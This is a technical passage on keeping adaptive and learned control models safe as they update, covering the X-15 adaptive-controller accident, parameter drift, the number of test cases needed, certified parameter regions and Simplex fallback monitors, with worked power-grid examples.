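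They treat the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor, and attribute the break-up to structural loads from that oscillation. They also say Adams apparently forgot to disengage the controller when he switched to manual control, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. The controller didn't start the emergency, but it prevented a recovery after the spin had ended.

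*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the first and only one in aerospace flight in which a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system lost its crew. The X-15-3 had flown 64 times before without such a loss. Even if those flights had been independent trials under identical conditions, we could have concluded only, with 95% confidence, that the risk was at most 4.6% per flight.

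Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, give the controller a larger role in the accident. They reconstructed the events from radio transcripts and modelled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. With the original controller, the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, spun and dived, but with a modern adaptive controller it completed the manoeuvre. They conclude that modern controllers would have made all of the programme's roughly 200 flights safe. The simulation is too weak to support this conclusion, because it assumed the 80% loss and did not reproduce the recovery from the spin.

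Mathematical analysis can reveal faults that simulation misses. NASA used describing-function analysis, a classical technique, to understand the MH-96's oscillation. Jeb Orr, who worked on the review, said that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found the oscillation.

### The Rohrs analysis

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved that some adaptive algorithms were stable, assuming the designer knew certain features of the controlled system's structure. But designers always leave out some fast effects, called unmodelled dynamics, such as the bending of a structure or the delay of a motor. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) examined how the algorithms behave when these effects are present.

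The algorithms change a parameter k at a rate proportional to the error e multiplied by a signal w from the system:

rate of change of k = γ · w · e

Here γ sets the speed of adaptation. Suppose a persistent vibration disturbs the measurements and therefore appears in both signals, with e = a sin(ωt) and w = b + c sin(ωt). Their product is

w · e = ab sin(ωt) + ac sin²(ωt)

The sine averages zero over time and its square averages ½, so with γ = 1, k grows by ac/2 per unit of time on average. The adaptation can't remove the vibration, so k keeps growing.

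In one simulation, Rohrs and colleagues gave the controller a constant command of 2 and added a disturbance of 0.5 sin(8t). The output appeared to settle into a steady vibration while a feedback parameter drifted until the system became unstable, so an engineer who monitored only the output error would have had little warning. A constant disturbance eventually had the same effect, and smaller disturbances only delayed the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving what remains quadruples that time.

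A vibration at 16.1 radians per second caused instability in another way. At that frequency, the system's response lagged by half a cycle, so the correction reinforced the vibration instead of cancelling it. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence in practical designs. Their analysis led to years of discussion and further research. The journal version appeared in 1985 with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström.

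### Parameter drift when data vary too little

Parameters can also drift because the data don't contain enough information to determine them. In the older stability theory, the parameters converge only if the inputs are "sufficiently rich", meaning that they vary in enough independent ways.

Suppose the load on a line equals 0.6 times the output of wind farm A plus 0.2 times the output of neighbouring wind farm B. If both farms always produce the same amount, the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients, 0.8. When each farm produces 100 megawatts, the true coefficients give a load of 80 megawatts, but so do 1.5 and −0.7. If B then shuts down for maintenance while A still produces 100 megawatts, the true load is 60 megawatts, but a model whose coefficients have drifted to 1.5 and −0.7 forecasts 150.

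Forgetting makes this more likely because the stored information about the farms' separate effects fades while A and B move together. After 200 such steps with a forgetting factor of 0.98, a small measurement error that makes their outputs appear to differ can move the coefficients about 57 times as far as it could before. Selective forgetting, as in the Danish wind power tool, reduces this risk.

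### Robust adaptive laws

Control engineers responded by changing the rules for adaptation. One change is a dead zone, which stops the adjustment while the error is small enough to be noise:

rate of change of k = γ · w · e if |e| > d, and 0 otherwise

If d exceeds the error that the vibration causes, k stops drifting. The designer therefore needs to know an upper limit on the error that disturbances can cause. If d is too small, the drift continues, and if it is too large, the controller ignores real changes.

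Leakage instead pulls the parameter back towards a reference value k₀ by subtracting σ(k − k₀) from its rate of change. In the vibration example, the average push of ac/2 balances this pull at k = k₀ + ac/(2σ), if a and c stay the same. The parameter no longer grows without limit, but it stays biased towards k₀ even when conditions have permanently changed.

A third approach is to keep every parameter within fixed bounds. The system that Rohrs and colleagues simulated shows what this requires. With a fixed feedback gain g, the full system is stable if

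229 + 458g < 31 × 259

The gain g must therefore be below about 17. The simulations started at 0.65, so a bound of 10 would keep the gain in the stable range. But the designer's simplified model, which omits the fast dynamics, is stable for every positive g, so the designer can't use it to choose between a bound of 10 and one of 100. Choosing a safe bound requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the model leaves out. Even then, a system that is stable at every fixed gain may be unstable while the gain is changing.

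*Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, gives such a proof for an algorithm with bounded parameters. The proof covers unmodelled dynamics, but only for linear systems that don't change over time and whose states the controller can measure.

Dydek and colleagues' modern X-15 controller also calculates how much of the error comes from actuators reaching their limits and adapts only to the rest. Recording interventions similarly keeps a model from learning a false relationship from an outcome caused by an action or a physical limit.

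NASA's Space Launch System rocket uses a fixed-gain controller with an adaptive part. The adaptive part strengthens the response when the rocket strays too far from its intended motion and weakens it when undesirable frequencies appear. In 2013, engineers tested the combined controller on an F/A-18 aircraft over more than 100 trajectories, according to NASA.

### Which lessons apply to learned models

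An adaptive model, whether a demand forecaster or a flight controller, can make small errors even when its parameters are unsound. Engineers can therefore also monitor how far the parameters have moved from their validated values and whether recent inputs vary enough to determine them. A dead zone, which stops updates when the error is small, is easy to add to any model that learns from errors. It also reduces revalidation because the model updates less often.

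The risk of physical instability depends on whether the model's output affects the system. A demand forecast doesn't normally change demand, so updating it can't cause an oscillation like that of the MH-96. When operators act on a model's warnings, its output does affect the system, but if the model is retrained monthly, they have weeks to compare versions. People have much less time to do this with a voltage controller that updates itself while it is running.

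The stability proofs generally don't apply to neural networks, because they rely on assumptions about the controlled system and the form of the controller that a large network may not satisfy. Bounds on individual parameters are also less useful in a network, because small changes can add up. For example, if the output of the 1,377-parameter network described earlier changes by one unit per unit of each parameter, moving every parameter by 0.01 could change the output by almost 14 units. For such a model, limits on outputs and actions are easier to relate to safety than limits on parameters.

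Robust adaptive laws also don't correct misleading labels. In the overload example, a lower bound of 40% on the estimate would ensure that warnings continued, but to set it an engineer would need to know that the risk was that high. The engineer could not learn this from the retraining records unless they included the operators' interventions.

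## Testing an updated model before it acts

Stability proofs rarely cover neural networks, so an operator relies mainly on tests to decide whether an updated model may replace the current one. The tests usually begin with stored data and end with limited real use, so that a bad update fails before it can do much harm.

Suppose a learned agent recommends switching actions for part of a power grid every half hour. A large solar park has just connected, and an engineer has fine-tuned the agent on data from the changed grid. The fine-tuned version is the candidate, and the original agent stays in use during the tests.

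### Tests on stored and simulated cases

The engineer first freezes the candidate, including its parameters, the code that scales its inputs, its alarm thresholds and the software it runs on. If any of these parts changes after a test, the result doesn't apply to the changed system.

The engineer then runs both versions on the regression set, a fixed collection of past cases that includes important emergencies, and looks for negative flips. This quickly reveals lost abilities, but only in cases that someone thought to store. Some stored answers may also be out of date. For example, opening a coupler that used to relieve a line may overload it now that the solar park feeds in nearby. Unless the engineer rechecks the answers, the test may count a correct choice by the candidate as an error.

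A second set contains data recorded since the solar park connected, from a later period than the fine-tuning data. Testing on it shows whether the update fixed the problem that prompted it. But a few weeks of summer records provide no evidence about winter and probably contain no emergencies.

The engineer can simulate the missing emergencies, combining high solar output with a line fault, a storm or a failed sensor as often as needed. However, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other physical AI systems, points out that the simulator's fidelity and assumptions limit what simulation can establish. If the simulator leaves out the protection equipment that disconnects solar inverters when the voltage dips, a candidate model can pass every simulated dip but fail during a real one.

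### Shadow operation and the actions nobody took

In shadow operation, the candidate receives live data and the engineer records its output, but nobody acts on it. This reveals practical faults that tests on stored data can miss, such as missing readings, wrong units, slow responses and crashes. It also shows how often the candidate and the current model disagree.

Shadow operation is close to a full test of a demand forecast, because the engineer can score both versions of the model against the same meter readings. It omits only the forecast's effect on the people who use it.

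For an agent that chooses actions, the evidence is much weaker, because the records don't contain the effects of actions that nobody took. Suppose the candidate would have opened a coupler at 10:00 but the current agent kept it closed. The candidate's input at 10:30 is then a grid state that the current agent's choice produced. Because the candidate is never tested on the consequences of its own decisions, the test can't reveal a mistake that builds up over several steps.

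Even if the candidate has a 98% chance of agreeing with the current agent on each decision, independently of the others, the two will agree on all 48 decisions in a day only 38% of the time (0.98⁴⁸). On the other days, the conditions recorded after the first disagreement are not the ones the candidate would have faced. The engineer can simulate the rest of those days, but the results are subject to the simulator's limits.

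### Limited release and rollback

A limited release lets the candidate's output take effect in a restricted setting, such as one substation during the day, with an operator approving each action. It provides the first evidence of how the candidate's actions affect the real grid and how operators respond to its advice. It provides little evidence about rare failures or conditions outside the restriction, such as winter evenings if the trial runs only during the day in June.

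Rollback returns control to the previous version of the agent. To make this quick, the engineer keeps that version ready with its own input scaling and thresholds, practises the switch and decides in advance what will trigger it, such as any overload after a recommended action. Rollback can shorten a failure, but it can't reverse a blackout that has already happened. The old agent also wasn't trained for the grid's solar park, and it may take over a layout it would never have chosen. If the engineer doesn't trust it in those conditions, control has to pass to a fallback controller or a person.

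### How many failure-free cases are enough

Even a test with no failures leaves some possibility that the failure rate is too high. Suppose the true rate is p and the cases are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p. With one decision every half hour, the exact formula gives:

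| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free cases | Time at one decision per half hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 62 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1.7 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 17 years |

A good candidate can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, it has a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 58,000. An engineer can allow one failure and still rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, but must then run about 4,700 cases.

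The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and come from the conditions in which the model will work. Half-hourly decisions on a grid are rarely independent, because the weather and layout at 10:30 resemble those at 10:00. In the extreme case where all decisions on the same day succeed or fail together, each day counts as one case, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 820 years. Pooling 100 sites could in theory reduce the 17 years to 62 days, but cases from different sites are not independent when the same storm affects them all.

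Simulation can produce the cases faster. The transient stability experiment described earlier took about 3.5 seconds per simulation, so one computer could run 299,572 simulations in about 12 days. The engineer can also concentrate on emergencies. If 1 decision in 10,000 is an emergency, 2,995 simulated emergencies without a failure show that failures in emergencies affect fewer than 1 in 10 million decisions overall. The engineer needs separate evidence for the other 9,999 decisions in 10,000, and all of these figures apply to the real grid only as far as the simulator matches it.

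### Why frequent updates weaken the evidence

A model that changes every day makes only 48 half-hourly decisions before the next version replaces it. If none of them fails, the engineer can rule out only failure rates of about 6% or higher. The engineer can't simply add earlier versions' decisions to the total, because each version may fail in different cases. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise argues that, for physical systems in general, nobody can presume that earlier evidence is still valid after a material change.

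An engineer can instead collect evidence about the updating procedure. If 59 updates in a row are safe, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the procedure's updates are unsafe. This holds only if the updates are independent and the procedure stays the same. Someone also has to determine whether each update was safe, so the problem of testing a version that existed for only a day remains.

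Frequent testing also lets more bad updates through. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of candidates that are worse than the current model. If 36 of a year's 365 daily candidates are worse, the probability that at least one passes is 84% (1 − 0.95³⁶). Retesting a failed candidate has a similar effect. A bad candidate tested three times independently has a 14% chance of passing at least once.

One remedy is to divide a risk budget among the tests. To keep the total probability of a false pass below 5% over 365 tests, the engineer can allow each test a false-pass probability of 0.05/365, or about 0.014%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 then takes 8,892 failure-free cases per test instead of 2,995.

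Reusing the same test cases is a problem even with a budget. After an engineer has adjusted dozens of candidates to pass one regression set, a pass may show only that the latest candidate suits that set. The engineer therefore needs some test cases that weren't used to build or choose the candidate, and has to replace them once their results have influenced the next candidate.

### Transfer assurance

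A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Retraining a model can invalidate parts of its safety case. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues) explains that current practice would require a complete new assessment, because even a small change in the training data can affect the model unpredictably. The paper proposes transfer assurance, in which some parts of the safety case stay fixed while engineers reassess the rest.

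The process has three stages. During initial development, engineers build the safety case and identify the assumptions it depends on. They then set up monitors for those assumptions. For example, if the safety case depends on the system encountering a hazard only once in 10 hours of operation, a monitor can count how often that hazard appears. When a monitor signals a change, people assess which parts of the safety case it affects. They may decide to restrict how the system is used instead of retraining the model. If they do retrain it, they plan the retraining and the reassessment together, so that limiting the retraining also reduces the reassessment needed.

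Picardi and colleagues build on AMLAS, an earlier method from the same group that divides the safety case for a machine-learning component into six stages. The table applies their idea to the switching agent, for a case in which the engineer froze the hidden layers, retrained only the last layer after the solar park connected, and left the operators' role unchanged.

| AMLAS stage | What might stand | What needs reassessment |
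|---|---|---|
| Safety scoping | The agent's role, with an operator approving each action | Whether the solar park creates new hazards, such as power flowing backwards |
| Requirements | The rule that a recommended action must not overload a line | Any limit based on how often overloads used to occur |
| Data | Records of how engineers collected and checked the old data | The new data, and whether the old data still represent the grid |
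| Learning | The reasons for choosing this type of network, and the training records of the frozen layers | The retraining of the last layer |
| Verification | The test methods, and the test cases whose correct answers have not changed | The candidate's test results |
| Deployment | Tests of unchanged hardware and of the fallback controller, where the solar park doesn't affect them | Monitor thresholds, shadow operation and rollback |

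Transfer learning mostly saves work on data and design. The old test results don't apply to the updated model, even if its hidden layers were frozen, because every output passes through the last layer. In the 1,377-parameter network described earlier, changing the 33 parameters of that layer can change the output for any input.

Some of the old agent's test results can still be reused. If the candidate chooses the same action as the old agent in 2,900 of 3,000 single-step tests, and the simulated grid in those tests is still correct, the engineer needs to simulate only the other 100 actions. In a multi-step test, results can't be reused after the two agents first choose different actions. A proof that an update keeps the parameters within a certified region could save more testing, but only for the properties the proof covers.

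Transfer assurance is a proposal that Picardi and colleagues support with examples rather than an experiment. They acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for partly reassessing models that learn incrementally. They also lack guidance on when to gather new data, relabel old data or restrict the system's use. An assessor would therefore have to judge the evidence for each part an engineer wants to keep. In the table, for example, someone has to show that the solar park doesn't affect the fallback controller before relying on the controller's old tests.

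### Validating a digital twin during operation

A digital twin is a model of a physical system that engineers update with measurements from that system. Errors in the twin matter most when a controller uses the twin's predictions to choose actions. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, built a system that automatically tests each update before the controller uses it.

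The system keeps a live copy of the model for the controller to use and an idle copy for training. After a drift alarm, it collects a batch of new data and fine-tunes the idle copy by training a small number of added parameters. It then collects more data and compares the two copies' prediction losses at each step. The comparison uses a block bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples short runs of consecutive steps to estimate how much the average difference could vary by chance. The idle copy replaces the live one only if its loss is lower at the 5% significance level. Otherwise, the idle copy continues training, and after three failed attempts in a row, the system can stop and call a person.

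Chen and colleagues first tried this on a simulated system with two state variables. They changed its behaviour at step 200. The alarm came at step 207, and the updated model took over at step 356. The software had used 100 steps of data for training and 30 predictions for the comparison, and it also had to wait for the outcomes of those predictions. Recalibrating the drift detector then took another 700 steps, during which a second change could have gone unnoticed.

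Over 30 repeated runs, some simpler methods that updated the model at every step without validating it followed the target more closely and broke fewer limits, partly because they had no waiting period. Validation made little difference to average prediction accuracy. It was more useful when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, because some runs without validation had high rates of limit violations.

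They then simulated a form of 3D printing in which a laser melts metal as the printer adds it. The controller adjusted the laser's power to keep the pool of molten metal within a set range of depths. From step 2,000, the researchers gradually changed the properties of the steel. The pool exceeded its maximum depth in 46% of steps without updates, 18% with an update at every step and 15.5% with the full framework.

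These figures don't show how much the validation contributed. All three updates in this print passed, so the test didn't block anything. The difference between 18% and 15.5% could come from updating in batches instead of at every step, and the researchers report no repeated prints to show how much results vary. The controller was also supposed to keep the depth below its maximum at least 95% of the time, so the 15.5% violation rate was about three times the 5% allowed. The bootstrap test compares prediction losses, so a model can pass it without meeting this requirement.

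The 5% level probably overstates the evidence for each update. In the two-variable experiment, each prediction covers 10 steps, so consecutive predictions share nine of them and their losses can be correlated over more than the three steps in each resampled block. Passing the test also depended on data from a short period. In another simulated print, without the depth limits, a second alarm came at step 4,871 although the steel had not changed again. The researchers explain that the first update had used data from a small part of the print, and that conditions changed as the nozzle rose.

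### When testing an update helps in intrusion detection

Software that detects attacks on computer networks also needs frequent updates, because normal traffic and attack methods change. In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) studied when it helps to test a retrained detector before using it. They used three public collections of network traffic and repeated each main experiment with 30 random seeds.

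The study compared four policies: never updating, deploying every retrained model, and two that first test each retrained model on 32 labelled records, half of them attacks. The ordinary test accepts a retrained model that scores at least as well as the current one, and the strict test accepts only a model that scores higher. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks detected and the share of normal traffic classified as normal.

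In one experiment, the traffic didn't change, and the software proposed updates at random. The researchers had trained the current model on 2,000 records per class and the candidates on either 512 or 2,000. The table shows the percentage-point change in balanced accuracy compared with never updating.

| Policy and records per class | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy every update, 512 | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
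| Ordinary test, 512 | −0.73 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| Strict test, 512 | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Deploy every update, 2,000 | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

With 512 records per class, updates lowered accuracy, and the strict test prevented most of the loss. With 2,000 records per class, updates caused almost no loss, and neither test produced a statistically significant gain. Most of the benefit of testing came from rejecting candidates trained on less data than the model they would replace.

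The result was similar when the researchers gradually mixed in traffic from a different period. With 2,000 records per class, deploying every update raised accuracy by 7.10, 3.90 and 1.06 points on the three collections. Neither test improved on this, and the strict one lowered accuracy slightly on UNSW-NB15.

How engineers prepare the candidate's inputs can matter even more. In an earlier version of the gradual-change experiment, candidates used the input scaling fitted for the original model, and deploying every update on ToN-IoT lowered accuracy by 4.95 points. When each candidate had its own scaling, the same policy raised it by 1.03 points. An engineer who saw only the first result might have blamed retraining for a problem in the preprocessing.

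Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also replayed 13 streams of traffic, most of them from CICIDS2017, in their original order. Deploying every update did no worse than never updating on any of them. The table shows three of the streams. The last column shows a much stricter procedure with a single risk budget covering all its tests, which can require more labelled records before a decision.

| Replay | Accuracy without updates | Deploy every update | Strict 32-record test | Risk budget |
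|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, Wednesday to Friday | 51.8% | +35.29 | +28.81 | +0.91 |
| CICIDS2017, within Wednesday | 84.7% | +6.47 | +5.77 | +0.56 |
| UNSW-NB15, trained on first 20% | 82.9% | +8.35 | +11.13 | +10.76 |

In the first stream, new types of attack had made the old model almost useless, and any delay in updating it lost part of a large improvement. The procedure with the risk budget lost nearly all of that improvement. On UNSW-NB15, where the old model still worked fairly well, the strict test scored highest and deployed far fewer updates. The researchers treat this comparison as descriptive, not as proof that the strict test is better.

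Passing a test did not guarantee later performance. In the earlier setup with shared input scaling, 23% of the updates that passed the ordinary test later reduced accuracy. The risk budget also can't account for later changes in the traffic, because it controls the probability of accepting a candidate that is no better on the kind of data in the test.

These results apply only partly to infrastructure. An intrusion detector doesn't choose actions that change its next input, and balanced accuracy gives no extra weight to catastrophic errors. The detectors also wrongly flagged about 27–31% of normal traffic in two of the gradual-change experiments, which the researchers consider too high for real use. When only 1% of records were attacks and the researchers drew the 32 test records at random, about two-thirds of the tests contained no attack, and testing no longer gave any protection. Emergencies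 on a grid are much rarer, so a small random sample would be even less useful there.

### The cost of delay and the cost of a bad update

Testing delays good updates as well as bad ones. The net benefit of a test is roughly

q · s · L − (1 − q) · D · g

Here q is the probability that the candidate is bad, s is the share of bad candidates that the test catches, and L is the loss from deploying a bad one. D is the delay in time steps, and g is the gain per step from a good update. The formula assumes that every good candidate passes.

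In the two-variable simulation, 149 steps passed between the alarm and the replacement, or 3.1 days at one step per half hour. If a good update would save €1,000 per half hour, 10% of candidates are bad and the test catches 80% of them, a test that takes this long is worthwhile when a bad update would cost more than about €1.7 million. A bad demand forecast that an engineer notices and rolls back within a day might cost €5,000 per half hour, or €240,000, so it would be cheaper to deploy the update at once and watch it closely. A switching agent that could contribute to a blackout might cause a far larger loss, and rollback would come too late to prevent it.

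A quick update also tends to help more when the current model is doing badly. In a sample of 250 drift alarms, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found correlations of about −0.7 between the old model's recent accuracy and the benefit of updating. The strength of the drift signal had almost no relation to the benefit. An operator should therefore use the current model's errors, rather than the size of the alarm, to decide how long to test its replacement.

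If a system takes actions, its operator can limit the old model's control while testing the updated one. The operator can require approval for every action, remove the substations near the solar park from the model's control, or switch to the fallback controller. Each measure has drawbacks, but it reduces the harm from an outdated model without deploying an untested one.

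## Setting limits on adaptation in advance

An engineer who expects to update a model many times can set limits before the first update, instead of relying only on tests of each new version. Some limits restrict the model's parameters so that every permitted version keeps an ability the original had. Others restrict the system's actions, whatever the parameters are.

### A certified region of parameters

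In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues start from a requirement on the old task, such as an error rate of at most 10%. Let θ be the current parameters, and let φ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An update method M uses new data D′ to propose a change to θ. The method is δ-safe if

E[ φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y) ] ≤ δ for every possible D′

Here the cases (x, y) come from the old task. The condition must hold for any new data, even data an attacker chose. A method that never changes the model meets the condition if the original model does.

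To allow real updates, the researchers look for a locally invariant domain (LID), a connected region of parameter values that contains θ and in which every model meets the requirement. Any update that stays inside this region is δ-safe, whichever algorithm produced it, a guarantee that EWC and replay do not give.

Finding the largest region of arbitrary shape is intractable, so the method uses a box, which gives each parameter a lowest and a highest permitted value. To certify a box, the software runs each test case through the network with ranges instead of single numbers. Every layer turns ranges of inputs and parameters into ranges of outputs. The software then compares the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class still scores higher, every model in the box classifies that case correctly. This takes at most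 four times as much computation as running the network normally.

A larger box leaves more room for learning. The software therefore maximises

size of box + μ · (δ − average worst-case φ)

The search adjusts the box and the penalty weight μ in turn, raising μ while the box violates the requirement. Because φ jumps between 0 and 1, it gives no useful gradient, so the search uses a smooth score based on the probability of the correct class instead. The final certificate still counts actual errors.

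The certificate also needs a margin because it comes from a finite sample. With N independent cases not used to find the box, and an accepted probability β that the guarantee fails, the margin is √(ln(1/β) / 2N). For N = 1,000 and β = 5%, this is 3.9 percentage points, so certifying 90% accuracy requires a worst-case accuracy of 93.9% on the sample. The formula is inefficient for rare failures. To certify a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it requires about 1.5 million cases, while the exact calculation for failure-free tests requires 2,995.

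A system can meet a requirement on its average error and still perform badly in emergencies, so the engineer has to set a separate requirement for emergencies and include enough test cases to check it.

### Projecting an update into the box

Suppose a model warns of an overload on a line if a·x₁ + b·x₂ exceeds 1, where x₁ and x₂ are the outputs of two wind farms as shares of their capacity. The original parameters are a = 1.00 and b = 0.50. The requirement is that the model classifies two old cases correctly:

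- Case A, with outputs of 0.8 and 0.6, is an overload.
- Case B, with outputs of 0.5 and 0.7, is safe.

If the box limits a to between 0.95 and 1.10 and b to between 0.45 and 0.60, the lowest possible score for case A is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 1.03, and the highest possible score for case B is 1.10 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.7 = 0.97. Every model in the box therefore gets both cases right.

A new cable then changes how power flows. Case C, with outputs of 1.0 and 0.2, used to be an overload but is now safe. An engineer retrains the model on a few new records, which gives a = 0.80 and b = 0.55. Projection moves each parameter that is outside its range to the nearest limit, so a becomes 0.95 and b stays at 0.55.

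| Case | Correct answer now | Original model | Proposed update | Projected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Overload | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.09 |
| B | Safe | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| C | Safe | 1.10 | 0.91 | 1.06 |

The proposed update would miss the overload in case A, and projection prevents this. But the projected model still gives a false alarm in case C, as does every other model in the box, because the lowest score any of them can give case C is 1.04.

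A model with a = 0.80 and b = 0.65 would get all three cases right. No certified box can contain both this model and the original, because it would also have to contain a = 0.80 with b = 0.50, which misses the overload in case A. A slanted region could contain both models and exclude that combination. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention such regions, called zonotopes, but develop the method for boxes.

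After the model has learned a second task, the software computes a box for that task too, and later updates must stay where the two boxes overlap. If the second box has a between 0.90 and 1.00 and b between 0.50 and 0.70, the overlap has a between 0.95 and 1.00 and b between 0.50 and 0.60, which is 22% of the first box's area. Each further task can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it, so the model may eventually have almost no room to learn. An engineer who has kept old data can instead compute one new box, around the current parameters, for all the old tasks together.

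### What the experiments found

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on images and text. Their comparisons included plain training, EWC, Learning without Forgetting, and InterContiNet, an earlier method that starts with a large box and shrinks it until it meets the requirement.

| Test | What adapts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits in five pairs | A small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer | Accuracy similar to the uncertified methods; InterContiNet's box often collapsed |
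| CIFAR-10, photographs in five pairs of classes | Only the classifier on top of ResNet18, an 18-layer network | Similar accuracy overall, and better when the task stayed the same but the kinds of image changed |
| Hate speech, one dataset followed by each of five others | Only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model | Sometimes slightly less accurate on the new dataset |
| Sentiment of text, English followed by other languages | Only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model | Similar to EWC, occasionally better |

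The MNIST network is small, with 1,816 parameters in its two convolutional layers. ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, but a linear classifier for ten classes on top of it has only 5,130.

The paper presents the certified and measured accuracies mainly in graphs. For CIFAR-10, the new method's certified minimum was below the uncertified methods' measured accuracy, even in the setting where its own measured accuracy was higher than theirs. A certificate covers the worst model in the box, so some gap between certified and measured accuracy is normal. In the hate-speech test, the researchers tested the new method with five language models but the EWC baseline with only one of them, so a better language model could beat the baseline even if the box reduced its accuracy.

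A follow-up test on MNIST shows how much the box can restrict learning. The network first learned two digits, then two more, and had to tell all four apart. With an ordinary box, its accuracy on the second pair was 20%, less than the 25% expected from random guessing. Accuracy rose to 39% when the 5% of parameters that mattered most for the first pair were fixed and the box was enlarged only for the rest. It reached 73% when the researchers used a little data from the second pair to decide which 82.5% of the parameters to fix. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 percentage points. Because the last method needs data from the new task in advance, an operator can use it for a planned change, such as a new solar park, but not for an unexpected one.

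Training on two MNIST tasks took 43 seconds with the method, 16 seconds with plain training and 70 seconds with InterContiNet. Computing the box took 13 of the 27 extra seconds over plain training, slightly less than half, although the researchers attribute most of the extra time to it.

The bounds also become looser in deeper and wider networks, because the ranges widen from layer to layer. Parameters in early layers contribute most to this widening, so the software may leave them almost no room to change. *InTAct* (2025) therefore limits the signals inside the network rather than the parameters. It records the range of each neuron's activations on the old task and keeps the network's response stable within those ranges, but lets it change elsewhere. *InTAct* argues that limits on parameters take a lot of computation and don't necessarily keep a model's behaviour stable.

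Other methods restrict the update itself, so they need no projection. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes language models that keep learning while their released file stays the same. It argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing certification, because test reports and approvals refer to one exact set of stored numbers. But if the model runs with updated weights, an unchanged file does not show that the model's behaviour is unchanged.

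### The guarantee covers only the old task

The definition of a δ-safe update includes no requirement on the new task. In the wind farm example, the projected model meets its guarantee but is still wrong about case C.

The guarantee can preserve a dangerous error. Suppose another line fails and case B becomes an overload. Every model in the box gives case B a score of at most 0.97, so none will trigger a warning. The certificate is still mathematically correct, but it now guarantees the wrong answer. The guarantee of safe policy improvement has a similar weakness.

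An engineer therefore has to check which old answers are still right before computing a box. The method works best for adding a new ability, such as assessing a second grid, while the old task stays the same, and is poorly suited to concept drift.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex arrangement limits a system's actions instead of its parameters. It dates from the 1990s, when engineers proposed it for upgrading control systems while they were running. It has three parts:

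- A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system.
- A fallback controller can keep the system safe, perhaps with worse performance.
- A monitor decides which of the two is in control.

The fallback controller can do less than the learned one, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. A fallback for a delivery robot might only return it to its path, without planning a route. But the fallback needs a different design, because a second copy of the same neural network could fail in the same situation. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to design faults that the duplicated parts share.

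Simplex suits adaptive systems because its safety proof depends on the fallback controller, the monitor and their model of the physical system, not on the learned controller. An engineer can therefore retrain the learned controller every night without repeating the proof.

### Why the switch has to come early

A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, require the monitor to switch if the proposed action could do either of these things:

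- bring the system into an unsafe state before the next decision
- leave it in an unrecoverable state at the next decision

If the system starts in a recoverable state, this rule keeps it safe. At each step, the monitor accepts an action only if the system will stay safe until the next decision and still be recoverable then. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over from the current state, which is recoverable.

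A rule that waited for danger would come too late. Suppose a train approaches a stop signal at 40 metres per second (144 km/h), and its fallback controller brakes at 0.8 m/s². With d for the distance to the signal, v for the speed and r for the braking rate, the spare distance is

h = d − v² / 2r

The train needs 1,000 metres to stop. When it is 500 metres before the signal, h is already −500 metres, and even with full braking the train would pass the signal at 28 metres per second.

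Suppose the monitor checks the learned controller's commands once a second, and the controller requests an acceleration of 0.5 m/s². In the next second the train would cover 40.25 metres and its stopping distance would grow by 25.2 metres, so the spare distance h would fall by about 65 metres. The monitor has to reject the acceleration if h is less than about 65 metres, which at this speed means within 1,065 metres of the signal.

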